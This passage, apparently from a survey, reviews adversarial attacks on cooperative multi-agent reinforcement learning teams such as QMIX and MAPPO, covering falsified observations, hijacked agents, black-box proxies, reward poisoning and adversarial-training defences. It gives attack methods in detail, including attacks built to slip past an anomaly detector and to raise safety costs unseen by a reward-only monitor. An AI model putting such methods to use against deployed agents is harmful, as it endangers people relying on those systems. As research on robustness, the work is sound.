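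A larger θ doesn't always work better, because the gradients can change quickly as the input moves. A dynamic version therefore starts with a small θ and increases it only after a failure. The table gives the team's win rate over 100 games for each combination of step size and target.

| Step size θ | Lowest-utility target | Learned target | Learned target with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 83% | 81% |
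| 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dynamic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty in the last column steers the learned policy away from targets that are hard to induce. As the condition 2Lε < m from the previous section suggests, a small perturbation may be unable to close a large gap between two utilities. Lin and colleagues added the squared gap to the attacker's training loss:

L = Σ [ (y − Q(o, a))² + λd² ]

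Q is the attacker's value for making the victim take action a, y is the training target for Q, and d is the difference in utility between that action and the victim's original choice. The attacker accepts slightly less harm at some steps in return for reliable success at the steps that matter. If one action loses the team 1 point but has a d of 6, and another loses it 0.9 points with a d of 1, the attacker should usually prefer the second.

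The measured benefit of the penalty is small. With dynamic steps, it raised the loss of reward from 10.54 to 10.62 and lowered the average perturbation from 9.01 to 8.33 in the L1 norm. With a fixed step of 0.9, the penalised policy needed a slightly larger perturbation than the ordinary one (9.80 against 9.62). Lin and colleagues do not specify which network supplies d. If it is the victim's, d is constant for each stored action because that network's weights are fixed, so it has no direct effect on the gradient.

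The results for the smallest step also suggest that utility gaps are not the whole explanation. The lowest-utility action always has the largest gap, yet it was by far the most effective target at θ = 0.1. How quickly the utilities move apart as the features change must matter too. A learned plan may also depend on several successes in a row, whereas walking away does some harm each time.

With the best combination, false observations made the team lose 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 it lost when Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker directly. The average L1 perturbation of 8.33 would be 0.087 per feature if spread evenly, but JSMA concentrates it on a few features. With a step of 0.9, it moves a feature by 45% of its range at once. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 could not change any feature that much, although its perturbation could reach an L1 size of 9.6. Leaving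 out discrete features, such as unit type, made no major difference to the results.

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) argues that a real attacker may be unable to alter the victim's observations or obtain its weights. Only the second step of the attack needs the weights. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could estimate the gradients by querying the network or train a copy of it, but they did not test either method.

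### How few wrong actions are enough

In those experiments, the attacker perturbed the Stalker's observations throughout the battle. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much harm a few wrong actions can do. They changed the victims' actions directly, so they assume that every attempted change succeeds. An attacker who can change only observations would still have to find a perturbation that causes the intended action at each chosen step.

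Their attacker learns both when to interfere and which action to impose by minimising

average of [ Σ_t r_t + λ × (number of changed actions) ]

A larger λ increases the penalty for each change and makes the attack sparser. Hu and Zhang trained the attacker with QMIX's own algorithm, even for a single victim, because the algorithm can use the full state during training. They trained five attackers per setting, discarded those with the highest and lowest win rates, and tested the other three for 1,000 episodes each. The ranges below cover those three.

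| Map and victim | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack | Average changed actions per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, one of 3 Marines | 97.2% | 0% | 4 of 23 |
| 8m, one of 8 Marines | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% | 5–7 of 27 |
| 2s3z, a Stalker | 97.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 11–12 of 120 |
| 1c3s5z, the Colossus | 99.5% | 0.3% | 3–4 of 46 |
| 1c3s5z, a Stalker | 99.5% | 80–86% | 46–52 of 60–68 |
| 1c3s5z, a Zealot | 99.5% | 77–80% | 42–45 of 56–61 |
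| 25m, one of 25 Marines | 98.4% | 66–74% | 45–52 of 57–63 |

The three rows for 1c3s5z come from the same team, which has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots. The team lost almost every battle when the Colossus took three or four wrong actions, but it usually won even when a Stalker or Zealot acted wrongly for most of the battle. Hu and Zhang attribute this difference to the Colossus being a large unit that contributes more to the team.

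The damage also depends on team size. In a team of 25 Marines, a single victim did limited damage even when it acted wrongly most of the time. When Hu and Zhang attacked five of the 25, about four wrong actions from each victim reduced the win rate to between 16% and 19%.

On 2s3z, the victim appears to be a Stalker, judging by the order of unit types in the map's name. Battles with this victim lasted almost the full 120 steps the map allows. This fits the replays Lin and colleagues describe, in which a hidden Stalker outlives its team. When Hu and Zhang attacked what appears to be a Zealot, the win rate fell to zero after about 23 wrong actions, and the battles ended after about 45 steps.

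The timing of the wrong actions made a large difference. When Hu and Zhang changed the 2s3z Stalker's action to the one with the lowest utility at a random 10% of steps, the team still won 91.1% of its battles. When they instead changed it at steps where the utilities differed most after a softmax, the win rate was 50.8%. An attacker that learned the timing but still imposed the lowest-utility action lowered the win rate to 22.1%, with about 33 changes per battle. Learning both the timing and the action lowered it to about 0.5%, with a third as many changes.

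Hu and Zhang give an example of why the lowest value can be a poor guide. Suppose an agent has three actions that lead to final rewards of 50, 49 and 48 if it plays perfectly afterwards. An attacker following the lowest-value rule would impose the third. But the second leads to a point where one more wrong action brings a reward of −100, while no path after the third ends below zero. An attacker who can change two actions should therefore impose the second. The rule fails here because ordinary action values describe the best outcome still possible, and an attacker who will strike again needs to know the worst. This may help explain why Lin and colleagues' learned policy did more harm than the lowest-utility rule.

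### Choosing a new victim at every step

Both of these studies fixed the victims before the battle. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) let the attacker choose the victims again at every step. Their method, RTCA, identifies the "critical agents" whose wrong actions would do the most harm at that moment, then uses a targeted form of FGSM to induce those actions, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

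To compare victims, RTCA needs an estimate of the team's return when some agents act badly. Zhou and Liu trained a separate joint value network for this purpose, which takes the true state and the joint action as inputs. Its training target is

y = r + γ Q̃(s′, **a**′)

where **a**′ is the joint action that the team actually takes next, including some random exploration, and not the best one, as in QMIX's target.

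RTCA uses differential evolution to search for the combination of victims and actions with the lowest Q̃. It starts with 400 random combinations, mixes them to create new ones and keeps those with lower values. With a single victim on 3s5z, eight agents with 14 actions each give only 112 combinations, so the attacker could check them all instead.

Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with random noise, FGSM, PGD and PAAD, which uses one learned component to choose harmful actions and another to perturb the observations. The four comparison attacks picked a random victim at each step. Each cell in the table gives QMIX's win rate in percent, first with one victim at a time and then with two.

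| Map | No attack | Noise | FGSM | PGD | PAAD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97 | 100 / 90 | 90 / 42 | 87 / 52 | 77 / 52 | 84 / 29 |
| 2s3z | 97 | 100 / 94 | 65 / 13 | 65 / 13 | 87 / 10 | 52 / 10 |
| 3s5z | 90 | 94 / 94 | 65 / 13 | 61 / 19 | 65 / 10 | 32 / 0 |
| 3s6z | 90 | 90 / 90 | 61 / 6 | 55 / 10 | 48 / 16 | 35 / 6 |

Adding random noise to one agent's observations did almost no harm, although in Lin and colleagues' experiments the team lost nearly every battle when one Stalker acted randomly. Evidently, noise within this budget rarely makes an agent choose a damaging action. PGD took 20 steps for each perturbation but was no more effective overall than single-step FGSM.

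RTCA's advantage is clearest on 3s5z with one victim, where the win rate was half of what it was under the other attacks. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, because each figure comes from only 32 battles. On 2s3z, for example, the difference between a 52% win rate under RTCA and 65% under FGSM is about four battles. On 8m, where all the units are of the same type, PAAD reduced the win rate more than RTCA did with one victim. Adding a second victim usually mattered more than the choice of attack, and with four victims on 3s5z both RTCA and PAAD reduced the win rate to zero.

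The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing critical agents. RTCA chooses the victims and their target actions together, while FGSM and PGD choose neither. Testing RTCA's choice of actions on random victims would separate the two effects.

Zhou and Liu tested whether RTCA needs its separate value network by using QMIX's own mixing network to choose the victims and actions instead. On 2s3z, the win rate was the same with either network, at 52% with one victim and 10% with two. On 3s5z, the one-victim attack was weaker with the mixing network, with a win rate of 48% instead of 32%.

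The equivalent test on VDN teams gave a different result. With one victim on 2s3z, the team won 87% of games when the attack used VDN's own joint value and 52% when it used the separate network. VDN's joint value is a plain sum of the agents' utilities, so a wrong action lowers it only by the difference between two of that agent's utilities, and the state cannot give one agent's mistake more weight than another's.

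RTCA left QMIX with half its wins on 2s3z, whereas Lin and colleagues' attack left it with none. One reason is that RTCA can't change any feature by more than 0.1. Another is probably that RTCA can switch to a different agent at each step. An attacker who keeps control of one Stalker can walk it away from the battle for good, but an agent that RTCA stops attacking can turn round and rejoin the fight.

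### Repetitions since 2025

The closest repetition of Lin and colleagues' experiment is *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which again attacks one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z and averages the results over ten random seeds. Its attacker is a transformer network that reads a sequence of past states and perturbations and produces the next perturbation in one pass. It learns from recorded attacks and favours perturbations that led to larger losses.

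This attack reduced the team's reward and win rate more effectively than five attacks from single-agent research. It also reduced the reward more than FGSMLW, the version of Lin and colleagues' method used for comparison. Judging by its name, FGSMLW uses FGSM with lowest-utility targets, which was not the strongest attack in the original study. The experiment confirms that falsifying one Stalker's observations can seriously harm the team. But the paper presents the results only as a plot, so it gives no figures to compare with the original study's 10.62-point loss or win rate of zero.

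*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) re-tested RTCA's way of choosing victims in groups of 50 to 400 agents, with less favourable results. The attacker chose a fixed set of victims at the start and then took full control of their actions. The study did not test QMIX or perturb observations. RTCA's search did more damage than random selection in 15 of 18 settings, but often by less than the variation between runs. In a battle game with 64 agents and eight victims, it did slightly less damage than random selection.

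The number of possible choices helps explain the poor result, since there are about 4.4 billion ways to pick eight agents from 64, even before considering their actions. Li and colleagues proposed a method that estimates how much the group's value would fall if each agent turned hostile, and adds victims one at a time. One of the method's two versions did the most damage in 17 of the 18 settings.

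Their value estimates also support the broader finding that some agents matter more than others. In the battle game, agents near the enemy were the most damaging to lose. In a taxi-dispatch task, the critical agents were near the centre of the map, where most passengers requested rides. Position can therefore make an agent critical even when all agents are the same type.

Zhu and colleagues reused the two-step design in 2026 for teams that must obey safety limits, again without testing QMIX. Their attacker aims to raise a safety cost while leaving the task reward almost unchanged. It chooses target actions for all the victims together and assumes that the teammates will partly compensate:

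**a**_M* = argmax over **a**_M of min over **v** of Q_c(s, **a**_M, **a**_U + **v**)

Q_c estimates the future safety cost, **a**_M contains the victims' actions, and **a**_U contains the other agents' normal actions. The adjustment **v** is the teammates' most helpful response within a set limit. The attacker then perturbs each victim's observation to bring its action close to the target. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this produced higher safety costs than the other observation attacks they tested. Wolfpack, an attack covered below with robust training, exploits the teammates' response by attacking the agents that help the first victim.

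No comparable study seems to have repeated Hu and Zhang's counts of how few wrong actions it takes to lose a battle. For QMIX, those counts still come only from the 2022 experiments, in which the attacker changed actions directly.

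## Comparisons across algorithms, attacker access and environments

Most of the attacks described so far targeted QMIX teams, so they don't show whether value decomposition itself makes a team vulnerable. When Lin and colleagues falsified one Stalker's observations, the QMIX team went from winning almost every battle to winning none, but a team trained with another algorithm might have done no better. Researchers have to run the same attack on teams trained with different algorithms to find out.

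### QMIX and MAPPO under the same attack

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares QMIX with MAPPO. MAPPO also trains centrally, but it uses a central critic instead of a mixing network. The critic estimates the team's future reward, and each agent's policy network learns from those estimates which actions to make more likely. Like QMIX's mixing network, the critic is used only during training.

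The MARLSafe test suite uses untargeted FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 to lower the score of an agent's preferred action. The score is a utility in QMIX and, in MAPPO, a logit that a softmax function turns into a probability.

Guo and colleagues ran 32 battles for each combination of algorithm and map. The two maps were 2s3z and 11m, a custom map with 11 Marines on each side.

| Map and algorithm | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack | Enemies killed under attack |
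|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 1.69 of 5 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 4.25 of 5 |
| 11m, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 5.53 of 11 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 8.66 of 11 |

Guo and colleagues write that the attack pushed both algorithms' win rates below 15%, but by their own figures only QMIX's fell that far. In replays, the attacked agents still seemed to fight normally but no longer coordinated.

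The MARLSafe paper doesn't specify how many agents its attack perturbed. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as perturbing all of them. Zhou and Liu's results make that plausible. Even with twice the budget, their FGSM attack left a QMIX team on 2s3z winning 65% of its battles when it hit one agent at a time, and 13% when it hit two. MARLSafe's figures are therefore probably not comparable with those from attacks on a single agent.

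### Is the mixing network to blame?

The QMIX and MAPPO agents had the same network structure. Guo and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference arose in training, and that the mixing network or the critic was an important cause. The agents use neither network during a battle, so either one could have affected the results only through the weights the agents learned in training. Several other explanations are possible.

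Luck in the battles probably doesn't explain the difference between MAPPO and QMIX on 11m, where MAPPO won ten battles and QMIX none. If the two teams had been equally likely to win, the chance that MAPPO would get all ten wins would have been about one in 2,300. But more battles with the same two teams wouldn't show how much the result depends on the training run, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

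A difference in the scale of the networks' outputs can't explain the result either. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all of a network's outputs by 10 changes neither the perturbation nor the ranking of the actions. Whether the perturbation changes the agent's action depends on the gap between the values of the best two actions relative to how quickly the perturbation can close it, which is the ratio m/(2L) from the analysis of a single victim.

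That ratio could differ because QMIX learns action values and MAPPO learns a policy. Suppose two actions lead to returns of 10 and 9.8. An accurate value network scores them 0.2 apart. A policy network learns to choose the better action more often, however small its advantage. If it chooses that action 99% of the time and the other 1%, their logits are ln 99 ≈ 4.6 apart. A perturbation that reduces the difference by 1 would change the value-based agent's choice but not the policy-based agent's. MAPPO's larger gaps could come with greater sensitivity, which would cancel the benefit. Guo and colleagues measured neither the gaps nor the sensitivity.

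If small gaps are the cause, the weakness comes from learning values and not from mixing them. Independent Q-learners would then be about as fragile as QMIX agents, but MARLSafe's experiments did not include them or VDN. In Zhou and Liu's experiments on 2s3z, VDN and QMIX teams did equally badly under the strongest attack on one victim at a time. This suggests that replacing the sum with a mixing network made little difference, though the comparison rests on few battles. (Certified bounds, covered later, offer another comparison of the two.)

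FGSM might also work better against Q-networks than against policy networks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has a main attack, Misalign, that uses no information about the victims' networks. In StarCraft, Misalign tended to hurt QMIX more than MAPPO at larger budgets, so FGSM alone doesn't explain the difference there. In a foraging game, where agents collect food on a grid, Misalign hurt the two almost equally, which suggests that mixing doesn't always make agents fragile.

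Experiments with other algorithms also suggest that the learning method contributes to the vulnerability. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared three algorithms without mixing networks. MAPPO and HAPPO, a related method that gives every agent its own policy, withstood false observations better than MADDPG did. The study attributes this to their centralised critics, but MADDPG uses them too. A more likely reason is that MAPPO and HAPPO learn from fresh experience by adjusting action probabilities, whereas MADDPG, like QMIX, learns action values from a replay memory. This is only an inference, because the study did not vary those features separately.

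The same study found that training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of its 18 tasks. MARLSafe's experiments used one group of settings for each algorithm, so part of MAPPO's advantage could come from tuning.

MARLSafe's action test is also evidence against a general weakness in QMIX. Guo and colleagues replaced one agent with a "traitor" trained to minimise the team's reward using only its own observations. MAPPO lost every battle on both maps. QMIX lost every battle on 2s3z but won two of 32 on 11m. This difference is too small to favour QMIX, but MAPPO no longer had the large advantage it had under false observations.

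These results give little reason to single out the mixing network as a source of QMIX's vulnerability. A direct test would be to train independent learners, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO several times each, using the same agent network architecture for all of them, and measure the gaps and sensitivities as well as the win rates.

### Corrupting the rewards during training

MARLSafe also includes an attack on training that reverses the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode. Both algorithms then had a win rate of 0% on both maps, even though nobody interfered with the final battles.

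The teams had learned to run away from the enemy. On 11m, the QMIX team killed no enemies and lost only about two of its 11 Marines per battle. Guo and colleagues explain that the attack reverses the sign of the largest rewards, which come from damaging and killing enemies. Suppose a team wins a 50-step battle, earning 12 points in its best five steps and 8 in total over the other 45. Reversing the best five changes the total from 20 to 8 − 12 = −4, so a team that avoids the enemy and earns nothing would seem to be doing better.

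QMIX collected more reward than MAPPO on 2s3z (5.32 against 0) but less on 11m (0 against 5.89), so neither algorithm was clearly more robust. This is unsurprising, because a reversed reward harms any algorithm trained on it, with or without a mixing network.

The test therefore gives little evidence of how one agent's false observation spreads through QMIX's shared error during training. An attack on training observations would be more informative. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* lists one, One4All (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which manipulates a single agent to poison the whole team's learning without access to the agents' policies. To isolate the effect of the mixing network, researchers would also have to give the same false observations to independent learners that do not share weights. Any harm to teammates in that group would have to come through the environment.

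### Attackers without the network weights

FGSM needs the victim's weights, which a real attacker may not have. Chen and colleagues designed an attack on QMIX teams, AdapAM, that replaces them with a copy learned from the team's behaviour. It works in three steps:

1. The attacker records the agents' observations and actions and trains proxy networks to imitate them.
2. At each step of the battle, a selection policy looks at the state and chooses one agent and a harmful action for it. The attacker trains this policy by reinforcement learning, with the team's reward reversed.
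3. The attacker finds a small perturbation that makes the proxy choose the harmful action, then applies it to the real agent's observation.

For the third step, it minimises

‖o′ − o‖ + max( max_(a≠t) Z(a) − Z(t), 0 )

where t is the target action and Z(a) is the proxy's score for action a. If the target scores 3 and its strongest rival 5, the second term is 2. It falls to zero once the target has caught up, and after that only the size of the perturbation matters. The real agent will make the same mistake only if the proxy imitates it closely enough.

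Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box attack, but the attacker needs the state and the team's reward as well as the recorded actions. During training, it must also be able to run the environment, and they assume that it can fully control the victim's actions.

They compared AdapAM with four other attacks on QMIX teams. AMCA searches for important agents much as RTCA does. Adversarial minority influence (AMI), described below, controls one fixed agent's actions. The table gives the teams' win rates in percent.

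| Map | Agents | No attack | AdapAM | MARLSafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| 8m | 8 | 100 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 25 | 32 |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100 | 22 | 16 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94 | 28 | 23 | 31 | 39 | 47 |

AdapAM was the strongest attack on the two smaller teams. On the larger teams, only MARLSafe, which perturbed every agent, did more damage. An attacker can therefore severely harm a QMIX team without access to its weights, even if it perturbs only one agent at a time.

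The ranking of the attacks is less certain because their budgets differed. On 1c3s5z, the largest change to any feature was 0.14 for AdapAM, 0.19 for Lin and colleagues' attack and 0.35 for MARLSafe. Chen and colleagues also describe MARLSafe's perturbations as random, although the original used FGSM with a budget of 0.05. Some of the competing attacks also look weak. On 8m, the team kept a quarter of its wins under AMI, even though AMI controlled one Marine outright, whereas Hu and Zhang had cut the win rate there to at most 0.2% by changing one Marine's actions at five to seven steps.

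AdapAM was also the hardest to detect. Chen and colleagues used a detector that predicts each agent's likely actions and flags unusual ones. They measured it by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 1c3s5z, the detector scored 0.57 for AdapAM and 0.82 for MARLSafe. With 27 Marines, the scores were 0.36 and 0.91.

### Attackers who cannot see actions

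Misalign needs much less information. The attacker can read and alter the agents' observations but has no recorded actions to train a proxy on. Instead, it tries to make the agents disagree about what is happening.

Suppose two Marines face enemy A, with health 0.50, and enemy B, with health 0.48, and each attacks whichever looks weaker. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker could make A's health appear as 0.55 to the first Marine and 0.45 to the second. If both still see B at 0.48, the first Marine attacks B and the second attacks A. The team splits its fire, even though each Marine chooses sensibly given what it sees.

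To find such perturbations automatically, the attacker trains an "alignment network" f to predict each agent's observation o_i from the observations of all the others, o_(−i). The prediction error is

L(**o**) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖ f(o_(−i)) − o_i ‖²

When the agents' observations agree, the error is low. The attacker then uses ten PGD steps to find perturbations that maximize the error. It needs little data for this, since observations from 1,000 steps worked about as well as the 5,000 steps normally used in the experiments.

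The tests covered 22 tasks, and most of the victims were MAPPO teams. In five of the six StarCraft tasks, Misalign did more damage at many budgets than an attack that imitated the victims' policies. On two of them, 10m_vs_11m and zerg_5_vs_5, it did almost as much damage as an attack with access to the victims' weights. It was less effective in foraging and warehouse tasks where agents could see only adjacent squares, because their observations had little in common for the alignment network to learn.

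The Hadamard attack also works without access to the observations. The attacker gives each agent a different pattern of +ε and −ε, with every pair of patterns orthogonal. With four features, for example, one agent could receive (ε, ε, ε, ε) and another (ε, −ε, ε, −ε), whose dot product is zero. The attack did more damage than random noise in the warehouse tasks, but barely more on three of the six StarCraft maps.

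Both attacks need many victims. Misalign remained strong when it targeted at least half the team, so it can't replace an attack on one agent. It targets the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others, on the assumption that these observations hold the information most agents share. Adding this rule to the Hadamard attack lowered the return by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 in StarCraft and the warehouse. With only one victim, the extra loss was often small.

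Return can also understate the harm. In foraging tasks, a team may eventually collect all the food but take much longer. At a budget of 0.2, Misalign more than doubled episode length in two of the ten tasks. Real robots would use more energy as a result of such delays.

### Attacks that raise safety costs

The MinMax attack by Zhu and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, is a two-step attack on teams with safety limits. The attacker needs access to the policies, the critics and the global state. The two-step design also worked in experiments on teams trained without value decomposition.

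The table gives results for six agents controlling robot hands. The attacker perturbed three agents with an L-infinity budget of 0.06. "MinMax" here is the version that chooses actions by their predicted safety cost.

| Algorithm | Reward: no attack / noise / MinMax | Safety cost: no attack / noise / MinMax |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 497 / 538 | 66 / 129 / 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 597 / 627 | 0 / 0 / 21 |
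| WCMASAC | 633 / 610 / 635 | 7 / 8 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 502 / 552 | 27 / 47 / 47 |

MinMax raised the safety cost of all four teams without reducing their reward, so a monitor that tracked only reward would have missed the attack. Random noise raised the cost just as much for MACPO and HASAC-Lag, and MinMax's advantage over noise for those two teams was that it didn't reduce their reward.

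Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound on how much an attack on m agents can raise the safety cost when it perturbs a single step:

increase ≤ 2m² ε L c [ p + γ/(1 − γ) ]

L limits how fast the policies respond to their inputs, c limits one agent's influence on the cost, and p is the highest possible chance that the next state is unsafe. Doubling the number of victims quadruples the bound, while doubling the budget doubles it. The measured costs grew more slowly. For MAPPO-Lag they were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 with one, two and three victims, whereas growth with the square of the number of victims would have given about 33 with two and 75 with three. Larger budgets didn't always do more harm. With two or three victims, the attack on WCMASAC was strongest at a budget of about 0.06.

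Computing the attack took about 0.6 seconds per step of the robot-hand task. An attacker would have to speed it up considerably to use it on hardware that reacts many times a second.

### Robot hands, quadrotors, traffic and power grids

The *Empirical Study* covers a much wider range of tasks than the StarCraft papers: six with robot hands, six with groups of quadrotors, three in traffic control and three in which solar-power inverters keep a grid's voltage within limits. All of them run in simulators that model real robots or use data from real roads and grids. Most need continuous actions, such as a motor's force, so the study tested MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO and left out QMIX, which chooses from a list of actions.

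Its 82,620 experiments are tests of 3,060 trained teams, each under 27 conditions. There was one team for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 pairings of algorithm and settings, and five random seeds. One condition had no interference, and the other 26 tested 13 types of uncertainty in two ways each.

| What changes | Kinds | Who is affected | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, greedy attack, learned attack | All agents or one | 6 |
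| Actions | Random, greedy, learned | All agents or one | 6 |
| Environment | Conditions such as mass, speed or electricity demand | Everyone | 1 |

The budget for observation attacks was 0.1 when they targeted all agents and 0.2 when they targeted one. The greedy attack changed the victim's action probabilities as much as possible at each step.

The first way of testing measures robustness, which is the team's return while the interference continues. The second measures resilience, which is the return after the interference has stopped and left the team in a bad position. For example, if an attacker makes a Stalker walk away from a battle, robustness depends on how the team copes without it, and resilience depends on whether the Stalker can come back and help.

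Teams that performed well without interference also tended to be robust to mild interference, but this relationship weakened as attacks did more damage. High win rates in ordinary StarCraft battles are therefore poor evidence that a team will withstand a strong attack.

Robustness to one kind of interference was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. For example, a team that coped well with wrong actions could still do badly with false observations. The study describes observation, action and environment uncertainties as uncorrelated, but its statistical test supports only the weaker claim that correlations between these groups are significantly lower than correlations within them. The same holds for attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents, although the attacks on one agent had larger budgets, so the difference could partly reflect attack strength.

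These results limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the StarCraft experiments. MARLSafe's observation test probably perturbs every agent, so MAPPO's advantage in that test may not hold when only one agent is attacked. The study's own ranking of algorithms also depends on the type of interference. MADDPG was the most robust to wrong actions, possibly because it adds random noise to its actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better with false observations.

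### Training settings

The *Empirical Study* also changed 15 training settings one at a time. Some widely used choices made teams worse on average, both with and without interference:

- Sharing one network among all agents usually hurt. In extra tests on common benchmarks, it helped only in StarCraft, and a later analysis favoured it for agents of the same type.
- Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a common way to estimate how much better an action was than expected, lowered performance. So did PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets.
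- Leaky ReLU worked better than ReLU. Its slope for negative inputs is small but not zero, so units don't stop learning.
- A higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy helped.
- More exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO, but its effect on MADDPG varied by task.

Early stopping also helped, but part of the gain comes from how the researchers selected the version to keep. They tested each team repeatedly during training, kept the version with the highest combined score for normal performance, robustness and resilience, and compared it with the final version on the same three measures. The selected version's combined score therefore can't be lower than the final version's, even if the difference is due to chance.

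The study's largest gains came from choosing the best settings for each task, which improved normal performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3% on average. These gains would probably be smaller in a fresh test, because the researchers chose the settings by the same measures. The settings also improved ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, which is better evidence that they are useful beyond the teams used to select them.

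None of these findings can be applied directly to QMIX. GAE and PopArt were settings for MAPPO and HAPPO only, and QMIX has no separate critic whose learning rate could be raised. QMIX agents can also share networks and use different activation functions, but the study did not test how these choices affect QMIX.

### Controlling an agent instead of its observations

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* presents AMI, an attack that takes over one agent without altering any agent's observations. The other agents see what the hostile agent does and react to it. The attacker doesn't need the other agents' weights or rewards. It uses the full state during training, but afterwards the hostile agent acts only on its own observations.

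The hostile agent learns from the reward

r_AMI = r_attack + λI

The first term rewards the hostile agent for harming the team, and the second, I, rewards it for steering its teammates towards particular bad actions. Another learning agent chooses those target actions during training, and a prediction network estimates how likely each teammate is to take them.

AMI measures the hostile agent's influence using only the part of mutual information that depends on how its teammates behave. Mutual information is high when the hostile agent's action helps to predict what a teammate does next, but the agent could raise it by adapting its own behaviour to its teammates', without changing what they do. In the experiments, rewarding the full mutual information often produced a weaker attack than having no influence reward.

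All the victims were MAPPO teams. AMI did more harm than the competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. On 10m_vs_11m, the hostile Marine caused its teammates to reach the enemy in two separate groups and spread their fire over several targets. Misalign also aims to break up a team's coordinated fire, but AMI did so through real events on the battlefield.

AMI also worked on physical robots. Ten small wheeled robots, trained in simulation, had to gather in one place, and one of them was hostile. Over ten trials per method, AMI scored an average of 5.43 points higher than the best competing attack. The score measures the distances between all the robots, so the hostile one can raise it by driving away, and the robots' final positions are more informative. In the photographed trials, the other robots gathered normally under the competing attacks, but under AMI one of the nine joined the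 hostile robot instead. The experiment shows that a hostile agent trained in simulation can mislead real teammates, but it did not test false observations on physical robots.

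## Trials of training methods meant to withstand perturbation

The most direct defence is to let a team practise under attack. In adversarial training, the team learns to do as well as possible while an attacker makes it do as badly as possible:

max over team policies of [ min over allowed attacks of the team's return ]

Nobody can compute the inner minimum for a StarCraft team, so every method replaces it with a particular attacker or a penalty in the loss. That choice strongly affects how well the trained team performs under perturbation.

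### Falsifying observations during training

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, carried four single-agent defences over to QMIX. Three of them falsify the agents' observations during training:

- FGSM training uses the one-step gradient attack.
- ATLA trains a second network to output the perturbations directly and rewards it when the team does badly.
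- PA-AD divides the work. A "director", which is itself a QMIX team with the reward reversed, picks a harmful action for each agent, and FGSM then searches for a perturbation that induces it.

The fourth method, policy regularisation, adds a penalty to QMIX's loss:

penalty = Σ max{ max over õ of [ max_(a≠a*) Q_i(õ, a) − Q_i(õ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action the agent prefers given the true observation, and õ is any false observation within the budget. If the worst false observation gives another action a utility of 3.5 and a* a utility of 3, the term is 0.5. Training reduces the term until a* leads by c, which Guo and colleagues set to 10. The penalty therefore acts on the utility gap that determines whether a perturbation changes an agent's action.

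They attacked every agent at every step, both in training and in testing. The L-infinity budget was 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on three smaller maps. Averaged over the four maps, the win rates in percent were:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 99.5 | 1.3 | 61.3 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 94.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 85.0 |
| Policy regularisation | 83.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 84.0 |
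| ATLA | 85.8 | 0.8 | 75.5 | 3.8 |
| PA-AD | 100 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.5 |

ATLA was the weakest attack, and teams trained against it were about as vulnerable to FGSM and PA-AD as plain QMIX. Guo and colleagues attribute ATLA's weakness to the size of the attacker's task. On 2s3z, an ATLA attacker has to output hundreds of numbers at every step, whereas PA-AD's director only picks one of 11 actions for each of five agents. Teams trained against PA-AD, the strongest attack, won at least 90% of their battles in every test on every map.

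Some defences made the team play worse when there was no attack. On 3m, the team with policy regularisation won 97% of its battles under FGSM but only 34% without an attack. One possible cause is the required lead of 10. This is half the maximum reward for a whole episode, and it may have pulled the utilities far from what the rewards justified. Guo and colleagues also applied this penalty while FGSM was perturbing the observations, so the team had little recent practice with unperturbed ones.

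ATSA extends the director idea. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, 2025) argue that teams often overfit to the perturbations they train on. Their director is trained to minimise the team's expected reward, with an entropy bonus for varying its choices. A second network turns those choices into false observations, and both networks train alongside the team.

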